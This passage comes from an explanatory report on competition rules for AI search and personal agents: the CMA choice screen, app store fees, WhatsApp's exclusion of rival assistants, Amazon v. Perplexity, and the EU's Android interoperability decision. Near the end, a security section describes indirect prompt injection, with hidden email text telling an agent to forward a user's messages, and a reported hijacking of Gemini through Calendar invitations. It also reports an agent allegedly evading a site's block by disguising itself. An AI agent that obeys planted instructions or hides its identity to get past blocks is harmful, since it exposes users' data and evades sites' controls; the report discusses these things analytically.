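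The main novelty was the "test-drive", which would let a person try an unfamiliar search engine for a short period, probably about two weeks, and then keep it, choose another or start a new trial. The CMA based this on the finding by Allcott and colleagues that people rated Bing more highly after using it. Users could also open the choice screen at any time from the settings menu. Android would get a single setting for the default search engine, which people now have to change separately in Chrome and the search box. Rival providers could check through a technical connection whether they are a user's default, which only Google knows today.

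The proposal excluded the Google Search app, on the ground that nobody would expect it to use another engine. It also excluded browsers made by other companies, including Apple's Safari, which handles more than two billion UK searches a month and where Google pays to be the default. The CMA said it would consider Google's distribution agreements separately, in light of the US case.

Google objected that yearly screens would annoy people and proposed a permanent switch in the device settings instead, according to *UK regulator toughens Google choice screen proposals as AI assistants rise* (Stan, 2026). The CMA had estimated that each showing takes a user about 25 seconds, worth a little under 14p at average UK wages. Google estimated that extending the screens would cost it around £5 million over five years, and the trial up to £5 million more. These sums are small for a firm that handles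 more than 90% of UK searches, but irritation is hard to value in money, and an annoyed user is likely to tap the first familiar name.

The CMA's proposed measures of success are a weaker part of its plan. It wants to measure awareness and engagement, rightly reasoning that someone who considers the alternatives and stays with Google has still made a real choice. A screen that pushed people towards products they disliked would be bad. But the CMA also expects the rule to improve competition by bringing rivals more users and data. If nearly everyone considers the list and picks Google, the screen could achieve high awareness and engagement without improving competition.

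On 23 September the CMA (2026) announced a revised choice screen that it described as stronger, with room for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the CMA gave two reasons, that more people were using AI tools to search and that Google had changed its own search service. In May, Google had put a newer Gemini model into its conversational AI Mode and redesigned the search box so that people could move easily from a search to a conversation. As Google's own product became more like an assistant, it became harder to justify keeping assistants off the list.

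| | January proposal | September revision |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | Only if general search is a core part of the service | Eligible if they meet search, technical and security criteria |
| Places | About 12, some by popularity and some at random | Up to 12; if more qualify, the five most popular and seven at random |
| Yearly repeat | Full screen that people can't skip | Small prompt that people can skip |
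| Trial period | Probably about two weeks | At least one week |
| Links to settings | None required | Providers can link directly to the default setting |
| Publishers' content | No rule | Listed providers must attribute it clearly |

On computers and iPhones that already have Chrome, people would see the full screen once, at the first major update after the rule takes full effect, and the smaller prompt in later years. Existing Android phones would get only the smaller prompt.

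### Objections from Google, OpenAI and DuckDuckGo

The CMA published about 30 responses on 26 October. Google argues that AI assistants fall outside the activity for which the CMA designated it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). The CMA had left the Gemini assistant out of that designation, and several publishers' groups had already made the same point. Google also says that assistants would push smaller search engines off the screen and send less traffic to publishers. The News Media Association (2026), which represents British newspapers, made the traffic argument in February, noting that assistants show no page of results beneath their answers.

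OpenAI supports including AI assistants on choice screens, but it objects to Google deciding which of them qualify. Under the January draft, Google would assess applicants every six months and report its decisions to the CMA. OpenAI wants clearer rules for the assessment and quick oversight by the regulator. Its objection is reasonable, since Google would be judging companies that threaten its main source of income, and six months is a long wait in this market. The draft also required Google to send the CMA a copy of any rejection within five working days, but the applicant would stay off the list during any dispute.

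DuckDuckGo's criticism is the most detailed. It calls the September version "significantly weaker than what Google already operates in the EU" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out*). The 30 million phones it says would be left out are already in use, and their owners would never have to make a choice. The CMA put the number of active Android devices in the UK at 40 to 50 million, so if DuckDuckGo is right, the full screen would miss 60% to 75% of them until their owners bought new ones.

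It also objects to how Google would fill the 12 places. The five most popular providers would appear every time. If 25 qualified, the other 20 would share seven places, so each would appear on 35% of screens. DuckDuckGo says people in France chose it three times as often after it reached the top five there. For the first six months Google would measure popularity by Play Store downloads, so the millions of people who download ChatGPT to write emails or get help with homework would count towards its popularity as a search engine.

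The same arithmetic partly supports Google's position. If only 15 providers qualified, each of those outside the top five would appear on 70% of screens. Ten more entrants, many of them perhaps AI companies, would cut that to 35%. Small search engines do have something to lose from a longer list of candidates, though Google has an obvious interest in saying so. Drawing all 12 places at random, as DuckDuckGo has asked, would remove the largest firms' guaranteed advantage. Some people would then not see the provider they already use, though under the CMA's plan they could look it up in the full list.

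After six months, the ranking would depend on how often people select each provider on the screen, so the exact formula matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of the people who see a small engine choose it, the same rate as for the engine in fifth place. If Google counts selections across all screens, the small engine scores 0.7%, because it appears on only 35% of them, and it can never catch up. If Google counts only the screens on which each engine appeared, both score 2%. The CMA could fix this by specifying the formula in one sentence of the final text.

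DuckDuckGo also complains that the yearly screen has become a notice that people can dismiss. It had warned in its earlier response that Google would design any such notice to get people past it quickly. But a yearly notice is less likely than a full screen to push people who left Google back to it. DuckDuckGo had proposed showing a full screen only to people who still have Google as their default, which would meet both concerns.

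The consultation closed on 9 October. The CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026) page still listed the feedback as under analysis when the responses were published, and Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, reported no decision by 5 November. The CMA expects to decide by the end of the year. In January it proposed that the rule take effect within six months of being imposed. On that timetable, UK users would first see the new screens in 2027.

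### A choice screen for personal agents

The UK screen could let someone put ChatGPT in Chrome's address bar and the home-screen search box. It would not change which agent opens when they hold down the side button or say the trigger phrase, and those matter more for a personal agent. The DMA also requires choice screens for virtual assistants, but only for those the Commission has designated. The screens since 2024 have covered search engines and browsers, so agents would need a new one.

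At set-up, a person can compare agents by name, price and a line of description, but can't tell how often an agent books the wrong date, whether it finds good hotels or whether it works with their bank and calendar. The description could state facts that a regulator can check in advance instead of a slogan. These could include whether the agent can buy without asking, whether companies can pay to be its first suggestion, and whether the user can move its memory to another service.

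A choice screen for agents might still lead more people to switch than the European search screens did. ChatGPT is now at least as familiar as Yandex was in Russia in 2017, and many people have used it. Someone who already prefers it could make it the default in a few seconds. Like the small search engines on the European screens, a newcomer with a better agent would have a name few people recognise.

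Newcomers would need a trial. People run enough searches in two weeks to form an opinion of a search engine, but judging an agent through ordinary use takes longer. Someone who books travel four times a year has only about a one-in-seven chance of booking any in a given two weeks, so the trial might end before the agent had done anything difficult. People could judge an agent better if the trial ended after a set number of completed errands, with a time limit of perhaps three months.

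For a fair comparison, the trial agent would need the old agent's memory, the user's accounts and the same access to the phone's functions as the preset agent. This access creates risks that a search trial doesn't have, since someone who tried three agents could leave copies of their inbox with three companies. The trial should therefore start with the agent asking before every action and end with the user choosing whether to keep it. If the user decides against it, the provider should lose its access and delete what it learned.

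It is also harder with agents than with search engines to decide what should happen if the user ignores the question at the end of the trial. For search, DuckDuckGo wants the choice screen to appear again instead of the phone returning to Google. An agent may by then be paying bills or watching for a cheaper flight, and switching back automatically could leave those jobs undone. The safest rule may be to let the trial agent continue the tasks it has already accepted but give it no new ones until the user decides.

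A choice screen would also have to cover every way of reaching an agent. In its deal with Samsung, Google paid for the side button and the spoken trigger together. If a choice screen covered only the button, the preset agent would still receive voice requests, and over time it would learn more about the user than the chosen agent would.

Even a screen that did all this would change only the agent default. In the Chicago example, someone who switches from Siri to ChatGPT still does not choose the hotel site, because ChatGPT chooses it instead. A regulator could require separate lists for hotels, taxis, groceries and other services. But at 25 seconds each, ten lists would take more than four minutes, and few people would read the last ones. The agent could instead ask users to choose a provider the first time each kind of service came up. Mozilla's results suggest that people in the middle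 of a task would mostly pick the name they already knew.

A choice screen cannot fix the action default, because no short description could capture how agents' habits differ. Users who care about these habits have to correct the agent as it works, and they can do so only when it shows them the options it did not choose.

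## How app stores, messaging services and shopping sites can shut out rival agents

Someone who picks ChatGPT on a choice screen may still find that it can't do what they need. An agent usually reaches a phone through an app store, and it may communicate with its user through a messaging service. To buy or book anything, it needs access to shopping and travel sites. The firms that run these services often have their own agents, and they can weaken a rival by refusing to list it, charging it fees or blocking it from the user's account.

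### Store fees and the Epic lawsuits

Apple has traditionally kept 30% of what iPhone users pay inside an app for digital products, including subscriptions. It takes 15% from small developers and from subscriptions after the first year. At the 30% rate, a developer gets $14 a month from a user who subscribes to its $20-a-month agent in the app.

For years Apple also enforced anti-steering rules, which stopped developers from using links or buttons in an app to send users to other ways to pay. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal trial court in Northern California, rejected Epic's antitrust claims but ruled that the anti-steering rules broke California's law on unfair competition. She ordered Apple to allow the links.

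The order took effect in January 2024. Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases users made on the developer's site within seven days of following a link. Card payments cost the developer roughly another 3%, so a $20 subscription sold this way still left the developer about $14. Apple also restricted how the links could look and showed users a warning before they left the app. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt, barred it from taking any commission on purchases outside the app and referred the matter to federal prosecutors.

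In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on any commission went too far. It sent the case back for Gonzalez Rogers to consider a fee based on what the links cost Apple, with some allowance for its intellectual property.

That fee matters to developers who sell agents by subscription. With no commission, a $20 sale on the web leaves the developer about $19.40. Apple and Google can fund their own agents from other income, and each collects a share of the revenue when a rival sells through its store. OpenAI can absorb such a fee more easily than a newcomer.

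Apple takes no commission on physical goods or on services that people use outside the app, so it earns nothing when an agent books a hotel room or orders shoes. But if a user asks an agent's iPhone app to buy a digital product such as an e-book, Apple could argue that its commission applies, even though the agent's developer isn't the seller. Apple also reviews every app and update before users get it. Review suits apps that change only when their developer releases a new version, but an agent can gain abilities without an update, through changes on its developer's servers.

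Epic did better against Google. In December 2023 a jury in San Francisco found that Google had unlawfully monopolised the distribution of Android apps and the payments inside them, even though Android lets people install apps from outside Google's Play Store. The evidence included deals that gave phone makers and game developers incentives not to back other stores. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to stop offering such incentives for three years and to let developers use other payment systems. Google also had to carry rival stores inside the Play Store and give them access to its catalogue of apps, except those whose developers opted out.

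The catalogue rule gives a new store plenty of apps before it attracts its own developers. A regulator could similarly let new agents use the leading agent's merchant connections unless a merchant objects.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict and the order in July 2025, and in October the Supreme Court refused to suspend the order. In November Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would lower Google's fees and replace access to the catalogue with an easier way to install approved rival stores.

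Apple, which has never let US iPhone users install another app store, fared better in its antitrust case than Google, which allowed other stores and then paid to limit competition from them. Google argued to the Ninth Circuit that Apple's victory should settle Google's case too, but the judges disagreed because the two companies compete in different ways. A company with a new agent platform may conclude that keeping it closed from the start is legally safer.

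### WhatsApp's exclusion of rival assistants

Companies use WhatsApp's business interface, which Meta runs, to send and answer messages automatically. OpenAI, Microsoft and smaller firms used it to offer their assistants as WhatsApp contacts. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude companies whose main product on the interface was a general AI assistant, with full effect from 15 January 2026. Shops could still use AI to answer their customers, and Meta AI remained built into the app.

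Meta said it had designed the interface for businesses serving their customers and that the volume of chatbot messages strained its systems. It also said people could reach AI assistants through app stores, websites and phones' operating systems.

In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and Brazil's authority issued a similar order in January. The European Commission opened its own investigation. In March 2026, Meta offered to readmit rival assistants in Europe if they paid for each message.

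A per-message fee that Meta AI doesn't have to pay can exclude its rivals almost as effectively as a ban. Suppose the fee is 5 cents per reply and a user gets 20 replies a day. The bill would be $30 a month, more than a typical $20 subscription and far more than a free service could recover. Agents also send many short messages to ask for approval or report progress, and each would add to the bill.

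In June 2026 the Commission imposed interim measures on Meta. It can do so before finishing an investigation if a firm appears to have broken competition law and waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. The measures do not settle whether Meta broke the law.

Meta's argument that rivals have other ways to reach users is strong for OpenAI, which grew without depending on WhatsApp. It is weaker for a small developer whose only product is a contact in a messaging app, and who would have to persuade people to install something new. The strain on Meta's systems could justify a limit on messages or a fee that covers costs, but it doesn't explain why a shop's AI may send thousands of messages while an assistant may send none.

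### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Shops can exclude an agent without controlling its distribution. In 2025, Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet, a web browser that works much like Chrome but includes an optional agent, the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, writes that when a user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next.

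Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents were not allowed in its store. The dispute centered on the user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a site. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant, so Amazon could not easily tell the agent from a customer.

According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get around it within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how its Assistant identified itself. In October, Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued the following month.

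Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. To win under the federal law, it had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, and that this caused at least $5,000 of losses in a year. Amazon counted the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet towards those losses.

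In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in Northern California, issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered users' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that an agent might therefore break the law by continuing to enter accounts on a site that had prohibited it, even with the account holder's permission. Chesney also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, according to Mondaq. Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond to cover its losses if the order proved wrong, but PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that she refused. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it heard the appeal.

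On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled it. Smith reasoned that the hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is a tool, so the court had to decide who was using it to enter Amazon's computers. The user's browser requests pages from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. Smith concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that sending instructions to the Assistant doesn't count as entering them.

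He also worried about what Amazon's reading of the hacking statute would do to ordinary people. The statute is mainly a criminal law, so if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, prosecutors might be able to charge its users with helping. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU had urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

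Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but Smith thought it was unclear whether customers would blame Amazon for a tool they had chosen themselves. Amazon's security expert described only one risk involving a shopping site, which was not Amazon.

The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court ruling on how the hacking law applies to AI agents. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

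*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin 2026) reports that eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Smith had left open whether the result would change if the record showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself was entering Amazon, so new evidence about how the software works could affect the outcome.

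### What Amazon can still do

The August ruling protects Perplexity from a hacking claim, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to give the Assistant access. Smith noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon can also block agents by technical means, as it did in September with Meta's Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop there began to see a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had agreed to.

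Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. It also said agents bypass the personal recommendations on its pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use a password without seeing it. According to Constantin, Meta declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

Amazon's policy extends beyond these two agents. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had added rules telling OpenAI's software not to fetch its pages, including the program ChatGPT uses to look things up when answering a question. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents.

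Muse may also be more exposed than Comet to the hacking law. Comet runs on the user's own computer, which was central to the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact Amazon's, and Amazon could argue that Meta is the one entering its systems. If a court agreed, the law would favour agents built into a browser or phone over agents that run on remote servers. That could benefit Google and Apple, which make both browsers and phones.

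The contract claim raises a different problem, because the people who accepted Amazon's conditions are its customers. A company can enforce such terms by closing customers' accounts, as Resy has threatened to do to people who use agents to book restaurants. The threat may be more effective than suing the developer, since a customer with years of orders and a paid membership values the account more than a new agent. Amazon's amended complaint may test whether Amazon can also hold Perplexity responsible. The Ninth Circuit also left tort claims undecided.

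Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Sellers pay it to place their products in front of shoppers, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle bypasses those advertisements. Perplexity says this is the real motive. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* agrees that agents could threaten Amazon's advertising income, but adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it was talking to companies that build them. Amazon also launched its own agents in 2025. Its other objections may still be valid, but the commercial motive gives a court or regulator good reason to ask for evidence.

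### Is the user's permission enough?

If an agent is thought of as an assistant, the account holder's permission seems sufficient. Few people would say that a secretary asked to log in and order printer paper also needs the shop's consent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) defends this view, arguing that an agent acting for a user claims no new right because it only exercises one the user already has.

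Amazon compares Muse with a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair when an agent's developer advertises a shop as part of its own service, but weaker when a customer sends the agent to a site the developer never mentioned. Muse fits both cases to some extent, since it lists some partners and can also open almost any website.

The Ninth Circuit's earlier case law gives Amazon some support. Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's accounts on several social networks. In 2016 the court held it liable under the hacking law because it continued to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though its users had given it permission to send messages through their accounts. The 2026 judges did not overrule this decision, but noted that the earlier court had assumed Power was the one accessing Facebook, whereas Perplexity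 had not been shown to access Amazon. Under the two rulings together, the user's permission may be enough when the user accesses the site, but not when the developer does.

Even if permission were enough to make an agent lawful, a site may have good reasons to refuse the agent, such as the load on its servers. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each open ten pages. If 50 of them switch to agents that each compare 100 pages, the total rises from 10,000 pages to 14,500, so 5% of the shoppers have increased traffic by 45%. Pattison and colleagues cite a case from 2000 in which a court stopped an auction-comparison service whose software made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in 2003 California's highest court rejected a similar claim by Intel over mass emails that had not damaged its computers. Limiting how fast each agent can open pages would solve most of this problem without excluding any agent.

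Fraud is a harder problem. Shops look for signs that a visitor is not the real customer, such as unusual typing, impossible speed or an unfamiliar computer, and a legitimate agent can show all of them. If a site relaxes its checks to let agents in, thieves with stolen passwords can pose as agents. Shops could tell the two apart more easily if agents identified themselves and proved that their users had authorised the purchase, but developers currently have little reason to build agents that do this. Amazon blocks the agents it can recognise, so a developer whose agent identifies itself loses customers to developers whose agents don't.

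Privacy concerns vary with the service, because a user's consent covers more of the data in a shopping account than in a private chat. Comet sends screenshots of the user's pages to Perplexity, and an Amazon account may contain the home addresses of everyone the user has sent a present to, but most of the data on a shopping site still belongs to the user. In a messaging service, most of what an agent reads was written by other people, who haven't given permission.

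### When US law requires a firm to deal with a rival

A shut-out agent developer might turn to antitrust law, but US courts seldom force a firm to do business with a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a telephone company had not violated the Sherman Act by filling its rivals' orders badly, even though a telecoms law required it to share its network. The justices worried that forced sharing would discourage firms from building valuable networks and would make judges set prices and terms, which they do poorly.

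The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, ended a long-standing joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell the other owner lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because a firm that turns down profitable sales probably expects to gain more from weakening its competitor. In *Trinko*, the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the limit of what the law forbids.

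Amazon looks safe under these cases. It never ended a profitable arrangement with Perplexity's agent, and it can cite security and advertising as ordinary reasons to refuse. Perplexity would also have to prove that Amazon has monopoly power in some market. WhatsApp is closer to *Aspen Skiing*, since Meta let rival assistants in and then removed them. But a US court would still ask whether Meta gave up profit by removing them, and Meta could answer that the chatbots cost it more than they brought in.

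In a 2025 ruling on Google's Android Auto system for cars, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant firm may break the law by refusing to connect a rival's app to a platform it built for outsiders, even if the rival could survive without the connection. The European Commission doesn't have to fit its case into the *Aspen Skiing* exception in US law. WhatsApp's business interface was built for outsiders, which helps explain why Meta has faced orders in Europe but not in the US.

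### Proposals for a right to delegate

Because antitrust law offers so little help, some scholars want a separate right for users. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines it narrowly as an account holder's authority to let an automated agent do what they could already do by hand. The user can withdraw permission at any time. The agent acts under the user's identity and can't exceed the user's own rights, so someone barred from buying alcohol couldn't use an agent to buy it. The right would not let companies collect data from a site for their own purposes, defeat its security checks or demand a special technical connection.

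One economic model compares three ways of assigning control. In a simplified example, a developer spends $10 million adapting its agent to one shopping site. The adaptation produces $16 million of value for the developer and its users. The agent also creates $5 million of expected fraud losses, of which $1 million falls on the developer and the rest on the site and other customers. Better security would cost $3 million and prevent all of those losses.

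If the site is allowed to refuse any agent, it can wait until the developer has spent the $10 million and then threaten to block it. If the site demanded half of the $16 million, the developer would keep $8 million, less than it had spent. Expecting this, the developer never builds the product, and nobody gains anything.

If users have an unconditional right to send agents, the developer goes ahead but won't pay $3 million for security that saves it $1 million. Subtracting $10 million in costs and $5 million in fraud from the $16 million in value leaves a total gain of $1 million. Under the third option, which Zhang and Xu call certified delegation, a site must admit any agent that passes an independent test and may refuse any that fails. The developer then pays for the security because its agent can't get in otherwise, and the total gain rises to $3 million.

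These figures are invented, and different ones could reverse the order. Leaving the decision to the site might be best if most of the value came from the site's own investment, or if one careless agent could expose millions of people's messages. The economists reach the same conclusion. They present their simulations as illustrations, not as estimates of what is at stake between Amazon and Perplexity. The argument is most convincing for shopping and travel, where much of the benefit depends on how well the agent knows its user, and least convincing for private messaging.

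Pattison and colleagues reach a similar position by starting from the user's interests. They would presume that a user may send an agent wherever the user may go, and would let a site restrict agents only to prevent a specific harm, by the least restrictive means that works. Agents would have to identify themselves and whom they act for, and sites would have to publish how they treat agents. These duties depend on each other because a developer has no reason to identify its agent if the site can then block it for being an agent, and it is unfair to ask a site to admit software that pretends to be a person.

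European banking law already contains something close to certified delegation. Since 2018, banks in the EU have had to let licensed companies see a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees, even if the company has no contract with the bank. The company must identify itself each time, and the bank may refuse only for justified reasons such as suspected fraud.

In 2020 the European Banking Authority published an opinion listing obstacles that some banks had created while nominally complying with access rules, including extra login steps that customers did not face in the bank's own app. A shop could do the same to an agent by showing it a security puzzle on every page or hiding delivery times until the customer logged in by hand. A right to delegate would therefore need someone to check how sites treat agents after letting them in.

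A certification scheme would also need someone to run the tests. A large developer could pay for certification more easily than a small one, and a body controlled by the biggest shops or the biggest AI companies could write standards that suited its members. OpenAI has raised the same objection to Google deciding which assistants qualify for the UK choice screen. Licensing by a public authority, as in banking, would reduce that risk, but approval might take months, and an agent can change considerably in that time.

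## Opening the operating system, search data and user memory to rival agents

Even if every shop admits a personal AI agent, Apple or Google still controls when it can listen, what it can read and which apps it can operate on a phone. Both companies have their own assistants, which benefit if rivals can't do these things. A new agent also starts without Google's search records or anything the user's previous agent learned about them. Interoperability mandates cover phone access by requiring companies to let rival products use the same technical functions as their own. Data-sharing orders cover search data. Moving an agent's memory still depends mostly on what its developer offers.

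### What an agent needs from a phone

Suppose the user who wants a hotel in Chicago has an Android phone and prefers ChatGPT to Gemini. The request must pass through four stages, and at each one Gemini had something ChatGPT lacked.

The user first has to call up the agent. Android phones listen for "Hey Google" on a low-power chip that runs all the time, so Gemini responds even when the screen is off. Scott Morton (2026), an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel who supports the EU's intervention, reports in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that Google had closed this chip to other companies. A long press on the home button, or on the strip that replaces it on newer phones, also opened Google's tools, which received whatever was on the screen.

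The agent then needs context, such as the dates of the trip, which may be in a calendar, and the budget, which may be in a message from the user's partner. Android has a searchable store, AppSearch, for data that apps keep on the phone. Google tied access to the default assistant role, which only one app can hold at a time, so a rival could not use AppSearch alongside Gemini. Google's Magic Cue feature draws on this kind of information to make unprompted suggestions, such as showing a flight number when a friend asks about it. An agent also needs live sound, camera images and screen contents for tasks such as translating a conversation or identifying an object.

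To book the room, the agent has to act inside other apps. Android offers two ways to do this. An app's developer can declare tasks, such as "send a message" or "create a note", which an agent can carry out directly. Alternatively, the agent can open the app in a separate virtual window and tap through it as a person would, while the user does something else. Google kept this second method, called Computer Control, for its own services. The second method matters more to a newcomer, because it works even with apps whose developers haven't declared any tasks. Agents may also need to change the phone's settings, for instance to silence it during a meeting.

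An agent can do some of its computing on the phone, which is faster, works offline and keeps data off remote servers. Google preinstalls a small model for this called Gemini Nano. Scott Morton writes that Google reserved the service that runs it, while the European Commission says outside developers could already use the model but had no guarantee of the same performance. An agent also has to keep running after the user locks the phone, but Android restricts what ordinary apps can do in the background.

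Scott Morton concludes that these restrictions together amount to substantial foreclosure. That is too strong for chatbots, since ChatGPT passed a billion users without any of this access. It is also not quite right for every agent, because Muse works in a browser on Meta's servers and can book a hotel without using the apps on the user's phone. Access to the operating system matters most for voice requests, personal data stored only on the phone, and services that people use through an app.

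### The Android decision of July 2026

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to give other companies free access to the operating system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified what this means for AI services on Android, which about 60% of mobile users in Europe use. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features. For five of them, Google may give access only to assistants that have a certificate.

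| Stage | Feature | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Calling up | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No |
| Calling up | Wake word that works when the phone is idle | No |
| Context | Data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Context | Suggestions and other help based on the user's situation | Yes |
| Context | Live microphone, camera, screen and speaker data | No |
| Acting | Tasks that apps make available to agents | Yes |
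| Acting | Operating apps through their screens | Yes |
| Acting | Changing the phone's settings | Yes |
| Computing | Google's preinstalled models | No |
| Computing | The rival's own models on the phone | No |
| Computing | Running in the background | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, counts 12 features, out of 13 in the April draft. Its count seems to differ from the Commission's because of classification. The commentary treats the draft's separate entry for integration with Google's own services as surviving under a new name, while the Commission puts access to Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several other Google apps under the tasks that apps make available. Both counts leave out the draft's separate feature for proactive suggestions, which would have let any app contribute to the suggestions a phone displays, according to the European Commission's *Consultation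 on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*. Rivals will still be able to build their own suggestions.

Google must give rivals access free of charge on every manufacturer's Android devices, even when their assistant isn't the default. It may not add unnecessary settings or warnings for the rivals' users. When Google gives its own services a new function within one of the 11 features, it must offer that function to others at the same time.

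Google must deliver most of this with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several wake words work at once, so that a user could call on one agent for travel and another for music. The April draft had set most deadlines at 1 January 2027. Muse reached three million weekly users within weeks of launch, so the seven extra months are a real setback for rivals.

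The decision does not regulate which agent is the default. Phone makers may still preinstall apps, set defaults and sell those positions. Google can therefore keep paying Samsung to open Gemini from the side button, which is not on the Commission's list. ChatGPT users will be able to use a wake word instead, but only after installing the app and setting it up. The mandate therefore mainly helps people who have already decided to switch.

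Free access is the term that gatekeepers dispute most on principle. Apple (2026) told the Commission in May that the draft would give competitors free use of models that cost billions of dollars to develop. Scott Morton expects such access to encourage investment, because start-ups and their investors would know that a new agent could work properly on European phones. Apple's objection has less force against the final decision, which covers only preinstalled models that Google already lets outside developers use. It doesn't require Google to share the much larger Gemini models that run in its data centres.

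A decision of this kind is binding, but it carries no fine. PPC Land points out that this is because it specifies a duty without judging whether the company has broken it. Google has challenged both this decision and a parallel one on search data at the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). A challenge does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it, so the 2027 deadlines stand for now.

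### The risk of a hijacked agent

Apple and Google both object that deep access for outside agents would endanger users. Their most serious concern is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A hotel's confirmation email might contain, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to forward the user's last ten messages to an outside address. The language model receives the user's request and the email as the same kind of text, and developers have no dependable way to make it follow only the request. An agent that can read and send messages may then forward them, whereas a chatbot would just give a strange answer.

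Apple adds that encryption offers no protection here, because the agent sees the messages after the phone has decrypted them. It also says that letting apps draw over other apps would help criminals imitate a bank's login page. It doubts that consent screens would work well, since few people can keep track of several agents with permanent access to their microphone, files and apps.

But Gemini has the same weakness. In 2025 the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hijacked it through text hidden in Google Calendar invitations and got it to operate lights and shutters in a home. The danger is therefore an argument against giving many agents deep access to one phone, but no reason to trust only the phone company's own agent. Suppose, as an invented example, that each such agent has a 1% chance a year of being hijacked. Someone who replaces Gemini with an equally secure rival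 still faces a 1% risk, while someone who runs three agents faces almost 3%. If one of the three is badly made, the risk is higher still, since attackers will look for the weakest.

The Commission was slow to accept the security objection. In June one of its directors, Rita Wezembeek, called it a "non-argument" because the Act already allows gatekeepers to take necessary steps to protect their systems, MLex (2026) reported. The draft decision had not included certificates, but the final decision four weeks later introduced them for five features. According to BNN Bloomberg, security experts agree that outside access could be dangerous, although some doubt that privacy is Google's main reason for resisting.

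The choice of which features require a certificate is open to question. The requirement sensibly covers all three ways of acting, but it does not cover live access to the microphone, camera and screen. A developer therefore needs only the user's consent to watch a screen that may show a bank statement or a private chat. The Commission may have reasoned that an agent that can only watch does less harm than one that can act, and ordinary apps can already ask to use the camera. But private information leaked from a screen is as hard to take back as a message sent by mistake.

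### Who issues the certificates

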